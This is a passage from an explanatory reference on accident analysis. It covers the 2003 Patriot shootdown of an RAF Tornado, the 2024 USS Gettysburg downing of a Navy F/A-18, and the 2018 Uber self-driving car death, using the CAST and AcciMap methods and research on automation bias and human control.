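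Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where software has many more chances to misidentify an object. Hawley worked on early studies that found the software too "brittle" for this, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot, it issued guidance that units should not use automatic mode.

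Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to control each step of an interception. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that a congressional report later put its success rate against Scuds below 9 per cent. The Army nonetheless came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper on the risks in 1992, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

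### The night of 22 March

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest official account. Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground staff had tested its IFF before engine start, and on the way back the crew noted that the IFF switches were in the right position. The pilot began to descend at just under 18,000 feet.

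A Patriot battery was watching the same airspace for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent matched the Patriot software's description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery. A symbol on the screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile hit the Tornado at 23:48 GMT, or 02:48 the next morning in Kuwait, and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

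The Ministry does not name the operating mode, but it says the crew launched the missile after having about a minute to decide, so the launch probably required a person's approval. It also says the battery was operating "autonomously", by which it means only that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters.

### What the two inquiries found

The RAF's Board of Inquiry worked in parallel with US Army investigators. The investigation took 12 months. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay to a study of the Tornado's IFF and to American data in a format that British systems could not easily read. Caplin (2004), the minister who announced the results, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

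The software's description of an anti-radiation missile contributed to the shootdown. It covered missiles from all over the world, but the board thought it should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement had no safeguard strong enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. Instructors had taught crews to fire early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats while neglecting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

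The battery was operating alone because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had no data link to show it the wider air traffic. The board thought a crew with more information about that traffic would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

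The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during its mission, although an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. The Patriot battery could send queries in the encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used.

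The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but they probably did not matter here. If the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, the Tornado could not have answered a Mode 1 query either. A data link would have been a better backup because it would have given the Patriot crew information that did not depend on the Tornado's own equipment.

The board also criticised the airspace planning. The pilot was following the published speed and height for the approach, but the planners had not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries. Another procedure covered aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could not use it without knowing that their IFF had failed.

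The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance throughout the war. Its task force found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links between Patriot, AWACS aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were far weaker than people usually assumed. The task force also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas this war involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

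A system can be right nearly all the time and still be dangerous, as those numbers show. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, or about one for every 20,000 flights. The rate was higher among aircraft that came within range of a battery, since many flights did not. But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so the two errors made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. An operator who has watched the software handle thousands of friendly aircraft correctly may conclude that it is almost never wrong. But an operator deciding whether to fire needs to know how often a "missile" symbol stands for a real missile, and that rate was much lower than the software's overall accuracy.

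### The nine steps of CAST

McCarthy (2013) reanalysed the accident in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by Leveson. The thesis used CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), the procedure for applying Leveson's accident model to past accidents.

1. Identify the system and its hazards. McCarthy's system is the prevention of friendly fire between ground-based missiles and aircraft. The hazards are that a friendly aircraft is within range, that the battery does not identify it as friendly, and that the battery engages it. Nobody can remove the first hazard, because the battery and the aircraft have to share the airspace.
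2. State the safety constraints and requirements. The battery must identify friendly aircraft correctly, must not fire at them, and must be able to call off an attack it has begun. Air and ground forces must coordinate their activities. One of the detailed requirements is a second means of identification in case the first fails.
3. Document the control structure. It ran from a joint headquarters in Qatar to separate land and air commands, then to the Patriot battalion and the RAF air wing, and finally to the battery and the Tornado. The data link between battalion and battery did not exist that night.
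4. Determine the events that led to the loss. McCarthy took these from the Ministry of Defence.
5. Analyse the physical process. The software misclassified the Tornado, and the battery failed to identify it as friendly. The battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, and the Tornado's crew did not know that their side of it had failed.
6. Move up the control structure and explain how each level contributed to inadequate control below it. This step takes up most of the analysis, and the table below gives its results.
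7. Examine overall communication and coordination. McCarthy found breakdowns in three areas: IFF codes and checks, the use of airspace, and the sharing of information about air traffic. The land and air commands had exchanged liaison staff, yet neither seemed fully aware of what the other was doing.
8. Look for changes that moved the system towards higher risk. McCarthy names the IFF failure and the missing data link. The second was no oversight, since commanders had chosen to let the battery operate without the link so that it could protect nearby troops.
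9. Make recommendations.

The constraint "do not engage friendly aircraft" went unenforced at every level McCarthy examined.

| Level | What it failed to do | Why, as far as McCarthy could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | Identify the Tornado by any means other than Mode 4 | It had no data link, and the crew had learned to trust the software |
| Tornado crew | Identify their aircraft as friendly | The cockpit gave no warning that the IFF had failed |
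| Patriot battalion | Narrow the missile criteria, provide a second means of identification, or train crews to identify targets | It needed the battery to protect troops and may have thought Mode 4 sufficient |
| RAF air wing | Test every IFF mode, or confirm replies in flight | It relied on the ground test and expected the cockpit to show any later fault |
| Land command | Tell batteries about friendly aircraft nearby | Unknown |
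| Air command | Allow for battery positions in the approach procedure | Poor coordination with the land command |
| Joint headquarters | Set adequate policies for IFF checks, shared airspace and missile criteria | It believed that testing IFF on the ground was enough |

McCarthy's main recommendations were these:

- Make the Tornado's IFF warn the crew of every kind of failure, including loss of power.
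- Test all IFF modes before take-off, check the codes against an independent source, and repeat the test in flight when a new authority takes over control of the aircraft.
- Set conditions that a battery must meet before it may operate without a data link.
- Match the missile criteria to the threats expected in the theatre, and send them by other means if the link is down.
- Train operators to identify targets independently of the software and to override it.
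- Give aircraft safe corridors past missile batteries.

Much of this repeats the earlier inquiries. The RAF commander who reviewed the board's work had already asked for the cockpit warning and for an IFF check after every take-off, and the Defense Science Board had asked for safe corridors. But McCarthy, searching level by level, also found that the battalion could have used the radio relay to tell the battery to narrow its missile criteria, and that the crew could have entered the narrower criteria by hand. Neither published summary mentions this, and it means that the missing data link does not fully excuse the broad criteria.

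The analysis is weaker at the higher levels of command because McCarthy had only short public summaries, which did not explain why the land and air commands failed to coordinate. His eighth step is also weak. It is meant to reveal a gradual move towards risk, but the two changes he names are faults that existed on the night of the shootdown. Hawley describes such a move, in which the Army cut the training and experience level of Patriot crews after 1991. None of the findings in the table concerns the constraint that a crew must be able to call off an attack.

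### Decisions made years earlier

McCarthy's control structure begins with the wartime headquarters, so it leaves out the manufacturer Raytheon and the Army offices that bought Patriot. *Machine Failing* (2024) starts with them and attributes the Patriot accidents to the "waterfall" method of development, in which engineers first settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system. Soldiers try the software only at the end, when changing its basic design costs too much. Raytheon followed this method after winning a contract in 1985 to modernise Patriot's software.

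The strongest evidence for this view is that testers had already discovered the fault that led to the Tornado's loss, which was that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. After the war, the Army Research Laboratory began a "Patriot Vigilance Project" to find out whether operators had been alert enough. The researchers ended up reviewing 20 years of Patriot's development and warned against blaming the operators too much.

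*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI by the policy group ARI, claims that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. The Tornado case only partly supports this. The Army could not have redesigned the software in Kuwait, but it could have narrowed the missile criteria, loaded the missing codes or held the battery back until its communications equipment arrived.

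### Why supervising a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. Without practice, operators lose the skills they need in an emergency, when the job is harder than usual. They also have trouble checking the machine's decisions. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person cannot check its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

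According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire the Patriot at the Tornado. The Army's own inquiry criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that simulators are of limited help because it is difficult to reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to step in.

After the war, the general in charge of Patriot training and doctrine at Fort Bliss asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people cannot stay highly alert for long when nothing unusual is happening, and that armies should not expect them to.

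A minute may have been enough time to fire, but it left the crew very little time to investigate. McCarthy judged that they could not have reached battalion headquarters over the radio relay in time to learn what the object was. They could consult only the battery's own display and its IFF result. The software had already taken the lack of an IFF reply into account when it classified the Tornado, so checking both gave the crew less independent confirmation than it seemed to.

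Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, made this worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, but CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

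Teaching crews to distrust the machine would not solve the problem either. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* disregarded correct information from their Aegis system about the flight path of an airliner and shot the airliner down. Operators have to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, which takes experience of its mistakes as well as its successes.

Operators also have to know what the machine will do next, as the loss of an F/A-18 on 2 April 2003 showed. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become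 ready fired. While searching for the ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

The tactical director's process model was wrong about both the battery and the airspace. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The people who devised the standby arrangement had added a human decision without ensuring that whoever made it would know its effect.

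The Army later changed the chain of command for engagements and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### Nominal control

Bode and Watts catalogued automated functions in 28 air defence systems and studied incidents involving four of them: Patriot, the Aegis system on the *Vincennes*, the Buk system that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor system with which Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. They argue that human control at the console has become "meaningless" in two ways. During an attack, operators lack the time, information and understanding to deliberate. Over the decades, as more of their work has been automated, they have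 also been left with less to decide, until their role is both minimal and impossibly complex.

Hawley's experience supports their point about the gap between rule and practice. The US military has long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. He found that developers and commanders thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet the requirement.

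Bode and Watts argue that the danger extends beyond air defence, because states that operate these systems every day come to accept a small human role as normal. This unspoken standard may undermine any formal one that diplomats agree on. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, likewise argues that weapons already in use have shaped how states think about human control. Bode and Watts propose requiring operators to understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and the situation around it, and to be able to scrutinise its choices.

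Not all of their cases point to automation as the cause of the deaths. They chose incidents that ended in disaster, so the study cannot show how often supervision works. They also accept that the Iranian crew was probably operating in manual mode. People without such automation make similar mistakes, as the F-15 pilots did in 1994. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired by accident, though many people had suspected a Patriot.

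Bode and Watts, however, claim that a person's approval may add no judgement of its own, which is not quite a claim about the rate of error. This seems largely correct for the Tornado. The Patriot crew had no independent information with which to disagree, partly because a shipment of communications equipment was late. The British board thought that a better-connected crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft, which implies that human control at the console was only nominal that night but could have been more than that.

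Bode and Watts also hold that control at the moment of use determines whether human control is meaningful. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay in Technology and Society by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that stress and time pressure make the moment of use the worst time for judgement, and that people should instead decide in advance which targets to attack and certify that a weapon identifies them better than a person would. The two views are closer than they look, because an operator can meet Bode and Watts's three conditions only if others have provided the training, displays and data links beforehand.

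### The military case for speed

Armed forces use automatic air defence because some attacks happen too fast for manual control. ARI notes that the United States has operated Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx ship-defence gun for decades, and that all of them can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a further human decision. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who tried to approve each shot would be overwhelmed.

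The results in 2003 support this case. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight definite successes and one probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. Failing to intercept a missile can be far worse than a mistaken shot. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software, which grew as the computer ran without a restart, kept a battery from intercepting a Scud. The missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

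Tighter human control also made it harder to defend against missiles. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask for permission. In Hawley's view, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected.

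None of this shows that the crew had to act quickly against the Tornado. They had about a minute, and the software would probably have corrected itself if they had waited. But if the object had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them, and they had no way to tell the difference. Better information would ease that dilemma more than an extra approval step would. In May 2026 the United States approved the sale of a network that connects air defence systems to Kuwait. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Poland's Patriot batteries already use the network and that Kuwait's request included IFF equipment. A network helps only while it works, and IFF and data links failed again when the USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in 2024.

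A compromise would be to allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles and require independent identification of anything that could be an aircraft, but this depends on how the software classifies the target. Such a rule might have saved the Tornado if it had treated a supposed anti-radiation missile as a possible aircraft. It would not have saved the F/A-18, because the screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist.

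## The 2024 USS Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy fighters returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for incoming missiles, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. The Navy released its investigation, heavily redacted, in December 2025. Its findings range from a software fault to a shortage of refuelling ships on the American East Coast. Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap, a diagram that arranges an accident's causes by level, shows how such distant causes can be connected.

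### Two missiles in about a minute

The *Gettysburg* belonged to the strike group of the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, made up of the carrier and the warships that protect it. According to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), the cruiser served as the group's Air and Missile Defense Commander, so its main job was to protect the other ships from air attack. Houthi rebels in Yemen had tried to hit Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023.

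Air Force Times gives the fullest account of the 152-page report. The group launched strikes on Yemen at about 17:00 GMT on 21 December. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00 it was without Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share data on positions and targets. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

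When the jets came back, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had a faulty radar, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A new watch was taking over in the combat information center, where the crew tracks aircraft and controls weapons. The ship's IFF had failed, and the new watch did not know it, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team concluded that they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

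The first Super Hornet's crew saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected. The second crew lit their afterburners and watched the next missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The crew's account conflicts with AP's report that the ship stopped this missile. The cruiser targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

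At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so a quicker order might not have prevented the second launch, but the delay left the third jet at risk.

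### Pressure at every level

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) treats safety as a control task involving every level of society. Governments pass laws, regulators turn them into rules, companies turn the rules into policy, managers turn the policy into plans, and staff follow the plans when they operate a hazardous process. Logs, incident reports and reviews carry information back up through these levels. Leveson's control structure has the same shape. Rasmussen was mainly interested in the pressures that weaken such a structure over time.

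Rasmussen pictured the choices open to people at work as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. Inside the space, people are free to vary how they work, and he compared their small experiments to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers steadily push for lower costs and people steadily look for ways to save effort, which moves work away from the first two boundaries and towards the limit of safe operation. Safety campaigns counter this only while someone keeps them going.

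People often cannot see how close they are to an accident, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence and the failure of one layer has no visible effect. Each person's remaining safety margin also depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Different people had decided its design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew's working patterns. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could see how the decisions combined.

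This resembles Snook's practical drift, but Rasmussen puts more weight on cost and workload as causes. He also makes the stronger claim that without the final error, another would very likely have set off the accident at some other time. That is plausible for a ferry line that sailed every day under the same conditions, but nobody can test it for a single accident.

The model also led Rasmussen to distrust some obvious remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people tend to use up the extra room, as when drivers with better brakes drive less cautiously. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give people practice working near it.

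### How to draw an AcciMap

Rasmussen developed the AcciMap with Inge Svedung as a diagram of how decisions at different levels contributed to one accident. His worked example is a truck accident that spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The diagram has six levels: government, regulators and associations, local government, company planning, the actions and physical events of the accident, and equipment and surroundings.

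1. Choose the critical event, the point at which people lost control of the hazard. In the example, the driver lost control of a dangerous cargo.
2. Add the physical consequences. The tank ruptured, and oil reached the reservoir.
3. Work back to the actions and conditions just before the event, such as the truck's speed, the snow and another truck that was blocking the road.
4. For each of these, look for earlier decisions that made it possible, and put each decision on the level of whoever made it. The transport schedule belongs to the company, and the national transport policy to the government.
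5. Draw an arrow from each factor to whatever it influenced. Where several conditions had to be present together, join their arrows with an "and".

The analyst can then examine the goals, information, competence and commitment to safety of any decision-maker on the map. Almost all of these people were busy with some other task. The person who scheduled the truck, for example, was trying to deliver goods, and the spill was a side effect.

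### An AcciMap of the shootdown

The AcciMap below is this reference's own illustration. It adapts Rasmussen's levels to a navy and uses findings reported by Air Force Times, TWZ, The Washington Times and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The right-hand column shows the links in place of arrows. The investigators made some of these links, and others are inferences.

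| Level | Contributing factor | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Government | None in the published findings | – |
| Navy as a whole | Too few refuelling ships on the East Coast | A joint exercise shrank from ten days to two |
| Navy as a whole | Software faults affected IFF on many warships | IFF failed repeatedly on the *Gettysburg* |
| Fleet command | The commander misjudged the group's accumulated risk | The group got too little questioning and support from above |
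| Strike group | Joint training was short, and the ships spent nearly 60% of their time under way apart | The cruiser and the carrier's aircraft were not used to working together |
| Strike group | Staff left known IFF faults largely unaddressed | The cruiser went into combat with unreliable identification |
| Strike group | The air defence brief lacked full approval and did not reach all units | The cruiser's watch did not understand how and when the jets would return |
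| Strike group | Commanders retasked strike jets to air defence | The flights no longer matched the plan |
| Cruiser | The new watch did not know that IFF had failed | The crew trusted an "unknown" label |
| Actions and events | The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed | They took the jets for cruise missiles |
| Actions and events | The captain decided to fire (critical event) | One jet was lost, and another had a near miss |
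| Equipment and surroundings | Link 16 was degraded, and two radars gave reduced coverage | The crew had fewer ways to check what they were seeing |
| Equipment and surroundings | The Houthis had just attacked with drones and missiles | The crew was expecting more missiles |

One line through the map starts with the refuelling ships. The exercise was meant to let the cruiser and the rest of the group find out what did not work, but a strike group official told investigators that in two days they "never got the chance" to try something and change it, and just moved down a list. The cruiser's later separation from the group made this worse. The *Gettysburg* operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined a few days before the strikes and took no part in planning them. The air defence brief needed the full approval of the air and missile defence commander,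 a role the cruiser itself filled.

When IFF works, a contact that gives no reply is probably not friendly, but when IFF has failed, a missing reply is worthless as evidence. Investigators traced the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This is a form of automation bias, though not simply blind faith in machines. Several watchstanders described frequent IFF faults, including out-of-date displays and tracks that spiralled across the screen, so the crew had good reason to doubt the system in general. But the people on watch did not know that they should doubt it that night.

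Rasmussen's model of migration partly fits the shootdown. A navy has no commercial competitors, but it does face heavy demand for ships and too little time for training and repairs. Shortening an exercise or sending a cruiser elsewhere may have been a reasonable response to that demand, and neither had an immediate visible effect on safety. But the watch change, the helicopter landing and the fault in the radar plane coincided by chance. Rasmussen argued that major accidents come from systematic migration, not coincidence. Here both seem to have mattered, since months of strain had left the group with few defences and bad luck on the night weakened those that remained.

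### The fleet commander and the captain

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation as fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, including the risk from the condition of its equipment and its level of proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to more questioning and better support.

In Leveson's terms, Wikoff had a wrong process model of the strike group's readiness, partly because of poor feedback. TWZ reports that information about the system failures did not travel properly up the chain of command. But early in the deployment, Business Insider reports, the Navy had already found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the cruiser work with other units. Wikoff's word "accumulated" suggests that the difficulty was in seeing the combined effect of the problems. A faulty IFF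 set is tolerable if the data link works and the crews know one another well, but by December the group could rely on none of these.

Certification may have hidden the change. A senior official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* said that fleet commanders certify units to deploy only if they are manned, trained and equipped. The group left the United States in September, and a certificate issued before then could not reflect three months of separation and failing equipment.

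The captain misunderstood the situation too, but the investigators judged him more harshly. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to him, and thought he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew. They also wrote that his team had been unable to help him understand the situation again and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* adds that, according to the investigators, people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. The investigators thought the group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, but the admiral had only about a minute to do so.

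Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025. News reports say that the Navy "relieved" him, a word naval officers use for routine handovers as well as dismissals. Navy officials told Military.com that he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances (*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command*, 2025). He had held the post for about two years, the standard tour. By contrast, when the Navy removed the *Truman*'s captain after a collision that February, it said publicly that it had lost confidence in him. The handover is therefore not evidence that Hodges was punished for the shootdown while his superiors were not. Wikoff's admission does not show that Wikoff faced any consequences, either.

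### What the diagram adds

The AcciMap is useful for connecting factors that the Navy's investigators had already found. They had looked well beyond the captain, and every entry in the table comes from published accounts of their work. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) sums up the causes as a lack of joint training, cohesion, and "forceful backup", the duty to speak up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. That summary does not mention IFF. On the map, the IFF failure spans three levels, and someone could have interrupted it at each one, by correcting the software, by repairing or compensating for the faults on the ship, or by warning the new watch.

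The top row is empty, but Rasmussen's levels begin with government policy and budgets, so an analyst also has to ask why the Navy had too few refuelling ships and who accepted a two-day exercise instead of a ten-day one. Kirk Lippold, a retired commander who captained the USS *Cole* when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public needs to know whether funding shortfalls contributed to the *Truman* group's losses.

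However, an analyst may be tempted to fill an empty row with whatever information is available. For example, an analyst might put the Navy's 18,000 unfilled posts at sea near the top of the map, but none of the published findings connects these vacancies to the *Gettysburg*. The senior official who gave reporters that figure was answering a question about ship collisions.

An AcciMap also doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The arrow from the refuelling ships looks the same as the arrow from the failed IFF, although nobody knows whether eight more days of training would have changed the outcome. The captain's decision is one entry among many, but he could have prevented the shootdown by holding fire, whatever had gone wrong before. The planners who shortened the exercise could only have made it less likely. That difference matters when deciding who should answer for the loss.

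Most of the remedies officials described are technical fixes or training. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system the cruiser shares with many other warships, and has begun 15 training initiatives. These address real weaknesses, but they would not necessarily show a fleet commander when several problems, each tolerable alone, had together become dangerous, which is the failure Wikoff described.

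### What the Navy withheld

The Navy released four reports together on the *Truman* group's accidents and redacted the one on the *Gettysburg* most heavily, removing names, punishments and many of the conclusions. It said it had taken "accountability actions", but a senior official told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Navy penalized the watch team, the captain or the officers above them. Press accounts of the report also do not explain why the battle watch captain gave no order for almost five minutes, or why the strike group did so little about faults that had persisted for weeks.

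Keeping the details of how American IFF fails secret is easy to justify, since they would help an enemy. But the Navy could have listed the punishments by rank and level of command without giving names. The lack of openness had already caused trouble inside the strike group. Accounts that the aircrew had shared with squadron mates reached social media before the report came out, and investigators attributed the leaks to anger that nobody was acting to prevent another shootdown or being held to account for this one.

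## The 2018 Uber test-car death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was sitting in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The investigators published almost everything they found, unlike the Navy after the *Gettysburg* shootdown. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers both the software's log, in fractions of a second, and the state government's rules. Other researchers have applied eight accident-analysis methods to the crash, so it is also a good case for judging those methods.

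### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system. The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software tracked each object it detected, assigned the object a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and then predicted the object's path from that class and the object's earlier positions.

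Two design features mattered that night. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Herzberg crossed where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

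| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
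| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second pause in braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The system had reported no sensor fault and had detected her in time to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it erased the record of her steady movement across the road, so its process model was wrong until the last 1.2 seconds.

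### Three missing layers of braking

Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required either braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could do on that road, or increasing the braking very abruptly. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers included this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator received no signal that it had begun.

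After the pause, the car would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that without these two rules, the car could have started braking at 1.2 seconds but would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 miles an hour, because another limit restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 miles an hour.

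The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

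The last layer was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

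### Above the driver's seat

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. The change removed a colleague who could also spot hazards and whose presence might have discouraged phone use. The remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to do the job properly.

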